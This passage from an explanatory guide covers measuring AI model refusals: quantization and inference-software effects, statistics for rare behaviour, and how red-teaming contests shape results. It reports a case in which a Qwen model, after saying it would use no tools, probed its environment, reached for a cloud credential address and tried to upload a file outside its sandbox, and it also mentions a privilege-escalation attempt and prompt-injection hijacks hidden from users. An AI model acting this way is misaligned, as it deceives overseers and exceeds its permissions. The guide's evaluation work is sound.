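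Some runners can also quantize the cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. This setting is separate from the precision of the weights and doesn't appear in the file name. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that a 4-bit cache turned 15% of Mistral 7B's refusals of harmful requests into compliance. The overall refusal rate barely fell, from 63.1% to 61.9%, because nearly as many replies changed from compliance to refusal. With a 2-bit cache, Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate dropped from 99% to 8%.

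*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of three small, unquantized models run in Ollama and in Hugging Face's Transformers library. It measures how much default settings add to other differences between the two programs. Scores differed significantly in 20 of 33 comparisons when both programs used temperature zero and the same limit on reply length, and in 27 when each used its own defaults.

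### Hardware and inference software

Pape and colleagues ran the same 16-bit weights on the same graphics card at temperature zero in six programs. The R1 distillation scored 78.5% on the maths problems in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. Much of that gap came from the extra start marker and the repetition penalty, which a tester can correct. Smaller differences remained because each program does its arithmetic differently. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points between programs.

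The software matters less when the answer is short, because small numerical differences have fewer chances to change it. When Blagojevich and Sunderland moved two unquantized models from Transformers to llama.cpp, 6 and 16 of 2,400 one-word decisions changed. Quantizing the same models to Q4_K_M within llama.cpp changed 139 and 84.

Changing the hardware and software together can produce large differences in security tests. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports results for gpt-oss-20b on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, with Transformers, and on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, with vLLM. The results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more, but the comparison can't show whether the card or the software was responsible. Pape and colleagues found gaps of about the same size between programs on a second type of graphics card, which makes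 the software the more likely cause, but they tested other models. To find out, someone would need to run both programs on one of Durner's machines.

Quantization can also make a model's answers depend on which prompts are processed together. Abbas and colleagues tested this with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit option built into Transformers, by regrouping the questions. In each of six models, regrouping changed at least 57% as many answers as going from 16 bits to 8 did. Running one prompt at a time avoids the problem.

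### A checklist for local runs

1. Save the file's source, exact name and SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from its contents (on Linux, `sha256sum` prints it). Matching hashes mean identical files. Different hashes don't prove that the weights differ, because the files may differ only in their descriptive information.
2. Print the complete text that reaches the model, with all its special markers, and compare it with the developer's documented template. Look for a missing template, a doubled start marker or a system prompt you didn't write. In Ollama, `ollama show --modelfile` followed by the model's name displays the template and any settings stored with the model.
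3. Log every setting, including those you didn't touch: temperature, top_p, repetition penalty, context length, maximum reply length, reasoning effort and cache precision. Add the runner's version and the hardware.
4. Make sure the file works before testing what it refuses. Patodiya's 15 programming tasks take about 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) recommends a test with 100 common words or a check of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text (unrelated to the company). The five broken files Patodiya measured had at least 27 times the perplexity of the originals, while working 4-bit files were within about 5%.
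5. Run a benchmark for which the developer has published a score, using the same prompts and settings. If your score is far lower, find the fault first. A matching score shows that the set-up basically works, but Kadadekar's results show that refusals may still have changed.
6. Repeat the disputed prompts on a 16-bit file, or an 8-bit one if memory is short, with everything else unchanged. If the refusal rate differs by more than chance would explain, report the finding as one about the quantized file.

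## Choosing the number of runs and judging rare behaviour

A tester who repeats a disputed prompt on a 16-bit file will rarely get exactly the 4-bit file's refusal rate, even if quantization made no difference. The size of this chance difference depends mostly on the number of runs, and a tester can work out how large it is likely to be before sending any requests.

### What ten runs can show

Tester A got 9 refusals in 10 runs and tester B got 2 in 10. Each result is an estimate of the refusal rate that tester would find with unlimited runs. A 95% confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

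The formula in most introductory textbooks works badly for small samples. For 9 in 10 it gives 71% to 109%. Wilson's interval avoids this problem. If k of n replies are refusals:

centre = (k + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84)

margin = 1.96 × √(k × (n − k) ÷ n + 0.96) ÷ (n + 3.84)

For B, the centre is 3.92 ÷ 13.84, or 28.3%, and the margin is 1.96 × 1.6 ÷ 13.84, or 22.7 points. The interval therefore runs from about 6% to 51%. The same calculation for A gives 60% to 98%. More runs narrow both ranges, but slowly:

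| Runs | Interval if 90% are refusals | Interval if 20% are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 6% to 51% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 11% to 33% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 13% to 29% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 18% to 23% |

A can say that the app refuses this question more than half the time, but not that it refuses "about 90%" of the time. B can't rule out a refusal rate of one half. Still, chance is unlikely to explain their disagreement. If both set-ups had the same refusal rate, a gap at least this wide would occur only about once in 180 tries. Ten runs each were enough to show this because the gap is so large. If the counts had been 6 and 4, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about two times in three.

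A tester who expects a smaller difference can estimate the number of runs needed. If the two true rates are p and q, this many runs of each set-up give about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level:

runs per set-up = 8 × [p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Telling a 30% rate from a 20% rate takes about 300 runs of each model file, and telling 30% from 25% takes about 1,300. Kadadekar found that the popular Q4_K_M format changed refusal rates by less than 3 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take about 3,000 runs of each file, so a forum user's finding of no difference after 20 runs of each doesn't contradict a report of a small one.

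It's important to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a model refuses a question 10% of the time, and several testers each repeat it until they get a refusal, then report "one in three" or "one in eight" depending on when they stopped. Their reported rates will average 26%, because an early refusal produces a high figure and ends the test before more runs can lower it.

### When nothing happens

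Testers often report that they tried something several times and it never happened. If a behaviour has probability p in each run, the chance of n runs without it is:

chance of no event = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour never appears in n runs, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the rate that would give a 5% chance of n clean runs. For more than about 30 runs, this limit is very close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean runs put the rate below about 3%, and a thousand put it below 0.3%. With only ten clean runs, the exact limit is 26%, so the tester could still have missed a behaviour that occurs one time in four.

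By the same rule, a tester needs about 3 ÷ p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, where p is the probability that it occurs in a single run. For a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, that is about 300 runs.

Forums make rare events hard to judge because most people don't post when nothing happens. Suppose a prompt produces a bizarre reply one time in 1,000. If 1,000 people each try it once, there's a 63% chance that at least one of them sees such a reply. If that person posts a screenshot and ten readers then try the prompt once each, there's a 99% chance that all ten get ordinary replies. They may accuse the poster of faking the screenshot, although everyone has reported honestly and the results don't conflict.

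### Ten replies to each of 30 prompts

Both formulas assume that runs are independent, meaning that once the overall rate is known, one result doesn't help predict the next. Many test sets break this assumption. Suppose A wants to support a claim about safety advice in general, sends 30 safety questions ten times each, and gets 120 refusals in 300 replies. Treating the replies as independent gives a refusal rate of 40%, plus or minus 5.5 points. That margin is too small because replies to the same question tend to agree. After a model has refused a question nine times, a tenth refusal adds very little information about how it responds to other questions.

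The design effect measures how much this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = total replies ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of replies per prompt. The Greek letter ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if replies to the same prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 if each prompt always gets the same verdict. A tester can estimate it from the overall refusal rate p and how widely the rates for individual prompts are spread:

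ρ = variance of the prompts' refusal rates ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

Suppose the model in A's test refuses 10 of the questions 90% of the time and the other 20 only 15% of the time. The variance in refusal rates between questions is 0.125, so ρ is 0.125 ÷ 0.24, or 0.52. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.52, or about 5.7, so the 300 replies give about as much information as 53 independent ones. After this correction, the margin of error is 13 points, so the refusal rate for questions of this kind could be from 27% to 53%.

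A could have learned more from the same number of requests by writing more questions:

| How A spends 300 requests | Effective sample size | Margin on a 40% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, once each | 300 | 5.5 points |
| 100 questions, 3 times each | 147 | 8 points |
| 30 questions, 10 times each | 53 | 13 points |
| 10 questions, 30 times each | 19 | 22 points |

An easier method gives nearly the same margin. A can work out the refusal rate for each question, then divide the standard deviation of those 30 rates by √30 to get the standard error. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the margin.

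This correction applies only if A is making a claim about safety questions in general. If A says only that the app refused these 30 questions 40% of the time, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and the margin is about 4 points. Repeating questions is also the only way to find out which ones get inconsistent replies. Testers therefore need many prompts to support a general claim, and many runs of the same prompt to support a claim about that prompt alone.

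Twenty rewordings of one jailbreak are closer to one independent prompt than to twenty. Ten attempts in a single conversation aren't independent either, because the model's earlier refusals are part of the input for its next reply.

### How often refusals change between runs

One run per prompt would be enough if models nearly always responded to the same prompt in the same way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this with 876 harmful requests and four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that set the sequence of random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers.

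Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across temperatures. When each temperature is counted separately, the share rises from 5–12% at temperature 0 to 13–24% at temperature 1. As with the labels Higton and colleagues collected, more repeats give an unusual label more chances to appear, so flip rates are comparable only between studies that repeat each prompt the same number of times.

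More than half of the flips were between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate for the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some flips occurred because the judge labelled identical replies differently. For Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0, all five replies were identical for at least 9 of the 81 requests that flipped.

Measured consistency also depends on which requests are tested. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By this measure, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A list without copyright requests would probably have shown much more consistent behaviour, so we can't assume that "a quarter of prompts flip" is true of language models in general. Larsen also cautions that larger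 models may behave differently.

To see how many runs a tester needs, Larsen compared small samples of Llama 3.1 8B's replies with the most common label across all five seeds. A single reply matched that label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three replies at temperature 1 raised the match to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the sampled replies are among the five used to determine the most common label.

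Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This is sensible for a benchmark with hundreds of prompts, most of which get a clear verdict, but three runs are far too few for a single disputed prompt. Three refusals in three runs could come from a model that answers 63% of the time. Since disputed prompts are often borderline, 50 or 100 runs is a better starting point.

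### The upload that Cohere saw

Rare behaviour became international news on October 26, 2026, when the Canadian AI company Cohere reported on its tests of a model made by Alibaba. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes how the model tried to send a file from a closed test environment to a storage container in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

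Cohere was running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than three million times since late August. The task was to write a rule that detects when a computer downloads a malicious file with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs it.

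Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its DNS settings, which tell a computer how to look up internet addresses. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket, a named container for files, but the request failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Franzen (2026) notes in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload command contained only a fixed test string, not the file list or the DNS settings.

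Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same prompt again the model wrote a correct rule. It would be easy to take the normal second run as a sign that the first was a fluke, or even that Cohere had made a mistake. But at a rate of one in 100,000, normal runs are what anyone should expect:

| Calls | Chance that none shows the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
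| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |

Someone who made 10,000 calls and saw no upload attempt would learn almost nothing about whether Cohere's figure is right. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 calls with no upload attempt. Cohere's figure is an upper limit, so the true rate may be lower, and ruling out a lower rate would take even more calls.

A replication also has to measure the rate in the same unit as the original report. Franzen gives the rate per evaluation call, while AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), a Reuters story, gives it per action. An agent may take dozens of actions in one task. At 30 actions per task, 300,000 actions are only 10,000 tasks.

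The rate covers all of Cohere's test calls, not repeats of the prompt that led to the upload. That prompt could trigger the behaviour far more often than others do, and one clean re-run can't rule out even a 90% rate. About 3,000 clean re-runs of the exact prompt, with nothing prefilled, would put the rate for that prompt below 0.1%. This is a much smaller test than 300,000 calls, and if the behaviour reappeared, researchers could study what triggers it.

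Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. The multiplication is correct, but an estimate based on so few events is very uncertain. If Cohere had seen exactly one event in 100,000 calls, the 95% interval would run from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000. The service could then expect anywhere from 3 to more than 500 attempts a week. The calculation also assumes that customers' tasks resemble Cohere's tests, but most people don't ask an agent to write rules about malicious downloads.

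### Why Cohere's prefill rates were so much higher

Waiting for such a rare event to recur is slow, so Cohere tried to trigger it. Its researchers gave the model the beginning of its own earlier output, including an unfinished command, and had it complete the command hundreds of times.

Constantin reports that the model used the address 169.254.169.254 in 23% to 36% of completions. Servers rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft fetch their temporary access keys from this address, and Cohere interpreted the requests as attempts to obtain credentials. When the researchers then added curl's option to save a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. An Alibaba file proxy was the most common of these hosts.

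These percentages are thousands of times higher than one in 100,000, but they measure something else. The unprompted rate depends on two things:

unprompted rate = chance of reaching the prefilled text unaided × rate after that text

Suppose a model begins a suspicious command in one call in 20,000 and then completes it with a watchlist host 20% of the time. The unprompted rate is one in 100,000, plus the rates for any other ways the model can arrive at the behaviour. Another model might also complete the command with a watchlist host 20% of the time but never begin one. Prefilling the start of the command would give the same result for both models, although only the first would ever do this on its own.

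A curl command that saves a download needs an address, so a model that has learned how curl works should supply one. This makes the jump from 4% to 92% less striking. If all the watchlist hosts appeared in web addresses, they made up about an eighth of the addresses before the change and a quarter after it. Most of the rise from 0.5% to 23% would then come from the model writing more addresses of every kind. The 0.5% figure is also unreliable, because it represents only a handful of several hundred completions.

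Prefill is still useful. Cohere started from text the model had produced, which is better than using a command the researchers made up. The completions show that the model readily produces certain addresses in this context, and a few hundred runs are enough to measure that. To estimate the unprompted rate, Cohere would also need to measure how often the model begins such a command on its own.

### The critics and Cohere's answers

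Critics said the evidence was thin. Cohere published one trace (a record of the model's reasoning and commands), which, according to Cornelißen, ends before the result of the upload command. The script Cohere released to reproduce the finding only has the model continue text from just before the web address, and it executes nothing. Some critics thought a half-written network command could itself steer the model towards suspicious addresses. Cohere answered that the model made the original attempt without a half-written command. This is a fair answer about the original attempt, but the percentages measured with prefilled text still aren't evidence of unprompted behaviour.

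An Alibaba Cloud host was the most common among the 64 addresses the model generated, but the list also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders. This mix looks more like the output of a model repeating addresses from its training than of one built to send data to a particular place, though it doesn't rule out a hidden channel. The bucket may not have existed. When VentureBeat, the technology news site Franzen writes for, sent a request to the same address, it got the error "NoSuchBucket". Nobody has shown whether the bucket existed during Cohere's test, or who controlled it.

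Other critics thought the model's behaviour was a normal part of the task. One, who writes detection rules professionally, called the finding a "nothingburger" because testing a harmless version of an attack is a normal way to check a rule. Franzen points out that the task was only to write a rule, and that uploading a file is different from downloading and running one. The model's stated reasoning doesn't support the critics' explanation, since it included a statement that no tool calls were coming.

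Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that the behaviour was left over from training. A model that practised tasks on Alibaba's own systems may have seen many uploads to Alibaba's storage and may occasionally repeat one. Cohere accepts that this is possible and says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. There's no direct evidence that anyone at Alibaba intended it.

The most serious gap is that Cohere published no equivalent results for Llama, gpt-oss, DeepSeek or its own models, so the finding doesn't show that Qwen does this more than others. Filling this gap with unprompted runs would be expensive. If two models receive the same number of calls and one shows no events, the other must show at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If that second model averages one event in 100,000 calls, reaching six would take roughly 600,000 calls to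 each model.

Cohere also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells models to businesses and governments in competition with Qwen, and its post calls for government rules on where models come from. That's a good reason to want the raw data. Cohere released the trace, the exact tokens and the script after the criticism began, but outsiders can't check a rate of one in 100,000 from a single trace. They would need the total number of calls, the number of events and the rule for deciding what counted as an event. The rule matters because Cohere was looking for more than uploads. It also reported that the model had tried to give itself administrator rights in a separate test. A company that looks for many kinds of suspicious behaviour across a very large number of calls is likely to find some in almost any model.

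According to Cornelißen, Alibaba had not replied to questions from VentureBeat or The Register by October 27. One real attempt, whatever its cause, refutes the claim that this model never tries to contact an outside server unprompted. That is reason enough for anyone who gives the model a command line and an internet connection to block all destinations except those the task needs. Someone who uses it only for chat, without tools, does not face this risk because the model cannot upload anything.

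Volunteers could run an easier comparison with the text Cohere released. They would give the same unfinished command to several models, each in its own chat template, and count the hosts that appear in a few hundred completions from each. They should also include ordinary curl commands from unrelated tasks as a control. If gpt-oss and Llama produced cloud addresses about as often as Qwen did, Cohere's prefill figures would give no reason to single out Qwen.

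## Recruiting and instructing the testers

Outsiders can't check Cohere's rate without the total number of calls, and forum threads nearly always lack that total too. Since people seldom post their failures, the share of posts that report a success depends on posting habits as well as on the model:

share of posts = r × a ÷ [r × a + (1 − r) × b]

Here r is the true success rate, a is the share of successes people post, and b is the share of failures they post. If a prompt works 2% of the time, and people post half their successes and 1% of their failures, about half the posts will report a success. If they post 5% of their failures, the figure drops to 17%. Nobody knows a or b for a real forum, so a reader can't calculate r from the posts.

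The number of successful jailbreaks is a poor measure of how easy a model is to break, because more people try to break popular models. If 10,000 people try to jailbreak model X and 1% succeed, there are 100 successes. If 500 people try model Y and 10% succeed, there are 50, even though the success rate is ten times higher.

The solution is to record the failures automatically. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test of the open model OLMo at the DEF CON hacking conference. The software logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't mislead the judges by showing only the replies that went wrong. Spot checks of the logs found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data.

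### Many reports of one trick

When a jailbreak spreads on a forum, a hundred people may paste it into the same model and report that it works, but together they have found only one weakness.

Removing exact duplicates can leave many near-copies of the same attack in the data. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents. They removed repeated attacks by comparing hashes, which catches only exact copies because changing a single letter changes the hash. A later search for similar wording found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person. The template behind these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so it's good evidence of a weakness the models share, but the 63 attacks are all one idea.

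Automated tools have the same problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which one attack tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies in new ways. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. That gap could be chance, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the larger collection contained more rewordings but few extra ideas. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but one tool passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

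### What four contests paid for

Organised contests can avoid some of these problems, but their prizes affect what people look for. The table draws on McGregor and colleagues for DEF CON, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) for the spring 2025 contest, and Dziemian and colleagues for the hijacking contest. The turnout figure for OpenAI's contest comes from *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a German research centre whose team placed near the top.

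| Contest | People | Prize money | What the organisers wanted | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo at DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 | $10,000, of which they paid $7,400 | Evidence that the model's documentation was wrong | 200 reports |
| Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | 44 specified kinds of misbehaviour, in 22 models | About 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts |
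| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | Over 5,900 | $500,000 | New kinds of fault, up to five per entry | Over 600 submissions |
| Gray Swan's hijacking contest, late 2025 | 464 | $40,000 | Hijacks that the user wouldn't notice, in 13 models | 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts |

The yields aren't comparable. An OLMo report was a written argument, and a good one could contain hundreds of replies. In Gray Swan's contests, a single exchange could count as a success.

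OpenAI's contest rewarded novelty. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the judges scored entries on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, and that the topics of interest included deception, sabotage and hidden motivations. Ten teams would win $50,000 each, according to Turkmenportal. A team that carefully measured a common, well-known fault therefore had little chance of a prize. False refusals, which many gpt-oss users were complaining about that month, weren't among the topics Infosecurity Magazine lists. The winning entries may describe real faults, but they don't show which of the model's faults are most common.

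The spring 2025 contest paid for quantity, speed and being the first to break a model in a given way, and also gave prizes for false refusals. The top five people each finished with 924 different successes, so speed decided their order. A five-way tie at such a high number suggests that they had run out of targets. If so, the scores can't show how much more they could have found.

### What happened when DEF CON changed its rules

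OLMo's documentation made statistical claims, for example that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad reply doesn't contradict that claim, which allows for up to 5 in 100. Ten bad replies to 100 questions chosen in advance would be good evidence against it, since that many would occur only about 3% of the time if the claim were true.

Most participants ignored this at first and handed in single jailbreaks. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt and a $500 prize for proof of a systematic fault. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, and the judges stopped paying for them by the end of the day. Software companies have a similar problem with open calls. Hale (2026) describes GitHub's separate public and private schemes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following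 flood of AI-generated reports*.

The new rules changed what the same people found. One security engineer, frustrated when the judges stopped accepting single jailbreaks, later won two of the $500 prizes and $1,000 for the best body of work. Another winner, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also started with a single jailbreak. After the organisers asked for statistical evidence, this winner tested whether OLMo would give legal advice and found that it would summarise laws that didn't exist. The judges wanted 20 different prompts instead of the first eight, and the finding led them to add a warning about professional advice to OLMo's documentation.

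The rules also excluded some findings. The judges had trouble grading replies in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day they accepted only English. After that, the contest couldn't reveal faults that appeared only in other languages, however many people looked for them.

### Measuring the effect of the instructions

At DEF CON, the prizes and instructions changed together, so nobody can separate their effects. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) varied only the instructions, using language models in place of human testers.

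A review of 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, found 13 ways in which the instructions or conditions differed. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while one told people to "make the AI behave badly". Human testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks. Some published reports didn't describe the instructions at all.

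For the experiment, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, physical health and psychological health) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with a recipe for a named poison as the example. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, and an automatic procedure refined them. They sent the prompts to five open-weight models, and a judge model scored the 20,812 usable replies.

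| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of what to look for | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Examples made the biggest difference, but the evidence for their effect is weaker than you would expect from 20,812 replies. Only two of the five original exercises gave examples, so the comparison is between two sets of instructions and three others, which also differed in many other ways. The comparison for definitions has the same weakness. When a stronger model wrote the instructions and attacks, neither effect was statistically significant if the analysis allowed for other differences between the five originals, but both were significant without that allowance.

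The result for detail is more reliable, because the researchers varied the level of detail within each of the five originals. The effect of detail depends on the type of harm. When the instructions asked for physical harm in general, 13.9% of attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded, compared with about 5% at the two more detailed levels. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate across the five models, at 22.7%. An organiser therefore can't assume that more specific instructions will always raise or always lower the success rate.

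Feffer and colleagues conclude that the kind of harm named in the instructions matters nearly as much as which model people test, but the five models they compared had fairly similar attack success rates. A typical change of model multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24, which would raise it to about 20%. When the researchers added a much better defended commercial model, the choice of model mattered far more than the instructions. A typical change of model then multiplied or divided the odds by about 5.7, enough to cut a 17% success rate to 3.5%.

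The experiment involved no people, and human testers might ignore a definition that constrains a language model. The study is still a good reason to publish the instructions with the results. If nobody asked the testers to look for bad legal advice, we learn very little about the model when they report none.

### Why 62,000 in 1.8 million describes no model

People often summarize the spring 2025 contest by its totals, which give a success rate of about 3.5%. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran it, also published figures for each model, some of which are below with the total for all 22 models.

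| Model | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |
| All 22 models | 1,797,957 | 62,137 | 3.46% |

The overall success rate depends on which models people chose to attack. The first and last models in the table have a combined rate of 3.5%, which is far from either model's own rate. If the two had swapped numbers of attempts but kept their own success rates, the combined rate would have been 4.4%.

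A model's attack success rate also depends on how the contest is run. OpenAI's o3 joined near the end, when participants already knew what worked on other models, which may have raised its rate. Contestants could also send thousands of exploratory messages, and each failure lowered the rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, which hide instructions in material the agent reads. Any weighted average of these would be at least 5.7%, so they must be counted differently from the 3.5% figure.

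People got every model to misbehave in every way the contest specified, so the success rate was 100% when measured by goals instead of attempts. A determined attacker might therefore still succeed against Claude, even though only 1.47% of attempts did, and the 100% figure doesn't imply that an ordinary attempt would succeed.

### The later hijacking contest

In late 2025 Gray Swan ran a contest on indirect attacks, such as an email with hidden instructions telling an agent to mark an important message as read. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply didn't reveal it. The organisers gave the models random names and chose each person's default model at random, so that reputations and list order wouldn't affect which models people spent their time on.

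The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Here too, the rate depends on the denominator, because participants could try an attack, read the reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. At least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%), despite its low success rate per attempt.

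Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading these rates as measures of security in real use. Participants didn't spread their efforts evenly, and a few skilled ones produced a large share of the results. Participants could also see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, so they think the ranking mainly reflects differences between the models.

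The researchers also selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all the models, leaving out some for models that can't read images. This is a fairer comparison, because skilled attackers could no longer concentrate on particular models. Opus 4.5 was still the hardest to hijack, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45%, but this was no longer the highest, as Qwen3 VL 235B had 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier had 51%. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had first worked on, which is to be expected when people try many times and submit their successes.

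The choice of target affected how widely the findings applied. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, but none of the attacks selected from those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus. A volunteer group that practises only on a weak model may collect hundreds of successful attacks but learn little about stronger models.

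### Are public contests useful or just good publicity?

Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed OpenAI's invitation to outsiders but asked whether such contests risk becoming "accountability theater". Weedon, who had led red-teaming at the games company Niantic, objected that the search for new faults could distract from known harms. OpenAI hadn't made clear which known risks it had dealt with or how the findings would change its decisions. The timing supports this criticism, because the contest opened on the day OpenAI released the weights. Its findings couldn't delay the release, and OpenAI couldn't repair copies people had already downloaded.

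Contests bring publicity. Holistic AI announced its place among OpenAI's ten winners in a press release that also promoted its AI governance platform. Developers also have an interest in how the results look. In the spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at the labs' request, so buyers can't avoid any of the seven that are vulnerable. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI entered its Beam model in Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest and helped sponsor the prizes. None of this means that the results are wrong.

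The organisers argue that outsiders find what staff miss. Weedon quotes OpenAI on the value of "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles", and Gray Swan wrote that public testing provides information that internal testing "often misses". Both claims are plausible, but readers can't check them without a list of what staff had already found, and neither organisation gives one alongside its claim.

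The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped analyse the hijacking contest. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the narrower argument that attackers adapt to each new defence, so a fixed list of attacks goes out of date. Contests bring in people who adapt in the same way, which is a good reason to hold them even if they don't produce a reliable rate for any model.

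The best evidence that outsiders can help comes from the small OLMo exercise. The organisers, who also judged the outside testers' reports, learned from them that their filter was more permissive than they had expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse but didn't block the reply, and OLMo didn't always refuse.

Finding enough skilled outside testers is getting harder. Gray Swan's contests became recurring events in 2026, and the autumn one offered $300,000. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's online community has about 15,000 members, but fewer people than before are able and willing to test the leading models. The top performer in the early contests was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading chatbots. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, so the company has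 added training and beginners' challenges.

### What to tell volunteers

Tester A doesn't need prizes to get a useful answer about household safety advice. A could recruit 30 volunteers and give them all these instructions:

> Send each of the attached questions once, in a new conversation, through the endpoint named below. Don't reword them. Save every reply and upload the whole file, even if nothing interesting happened. If you want to try questions of your own, do it afterwards and put the replies in a separate file.

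A can calculate a refusal rate from the first file because it includes the ordinary replies. The second may contain a question A would not have thought to ask, which A can develop into a new list of questions. At least one volunteer should know enough chemistry to notice when a confident answer leaves out a dangerous combination.

A could also test how much the instructions affect human testers, which Feffer and colleagues' experiment couldn't show. For the second file, A would randomly assign half the volunteers to receive three examples of bad safety advice and the other half to receive none. If the volunteers with examples find more faults, but mostly of the three kinds they were shown, A will know to leave the examples out the next time the aim is to find new kinds of fault.

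## Scoring the replies

Once A's volunteers have uploaded their files, someone has to decide which replies are refusals. Suppose the files contain these ten replies to the question about household cleaners:

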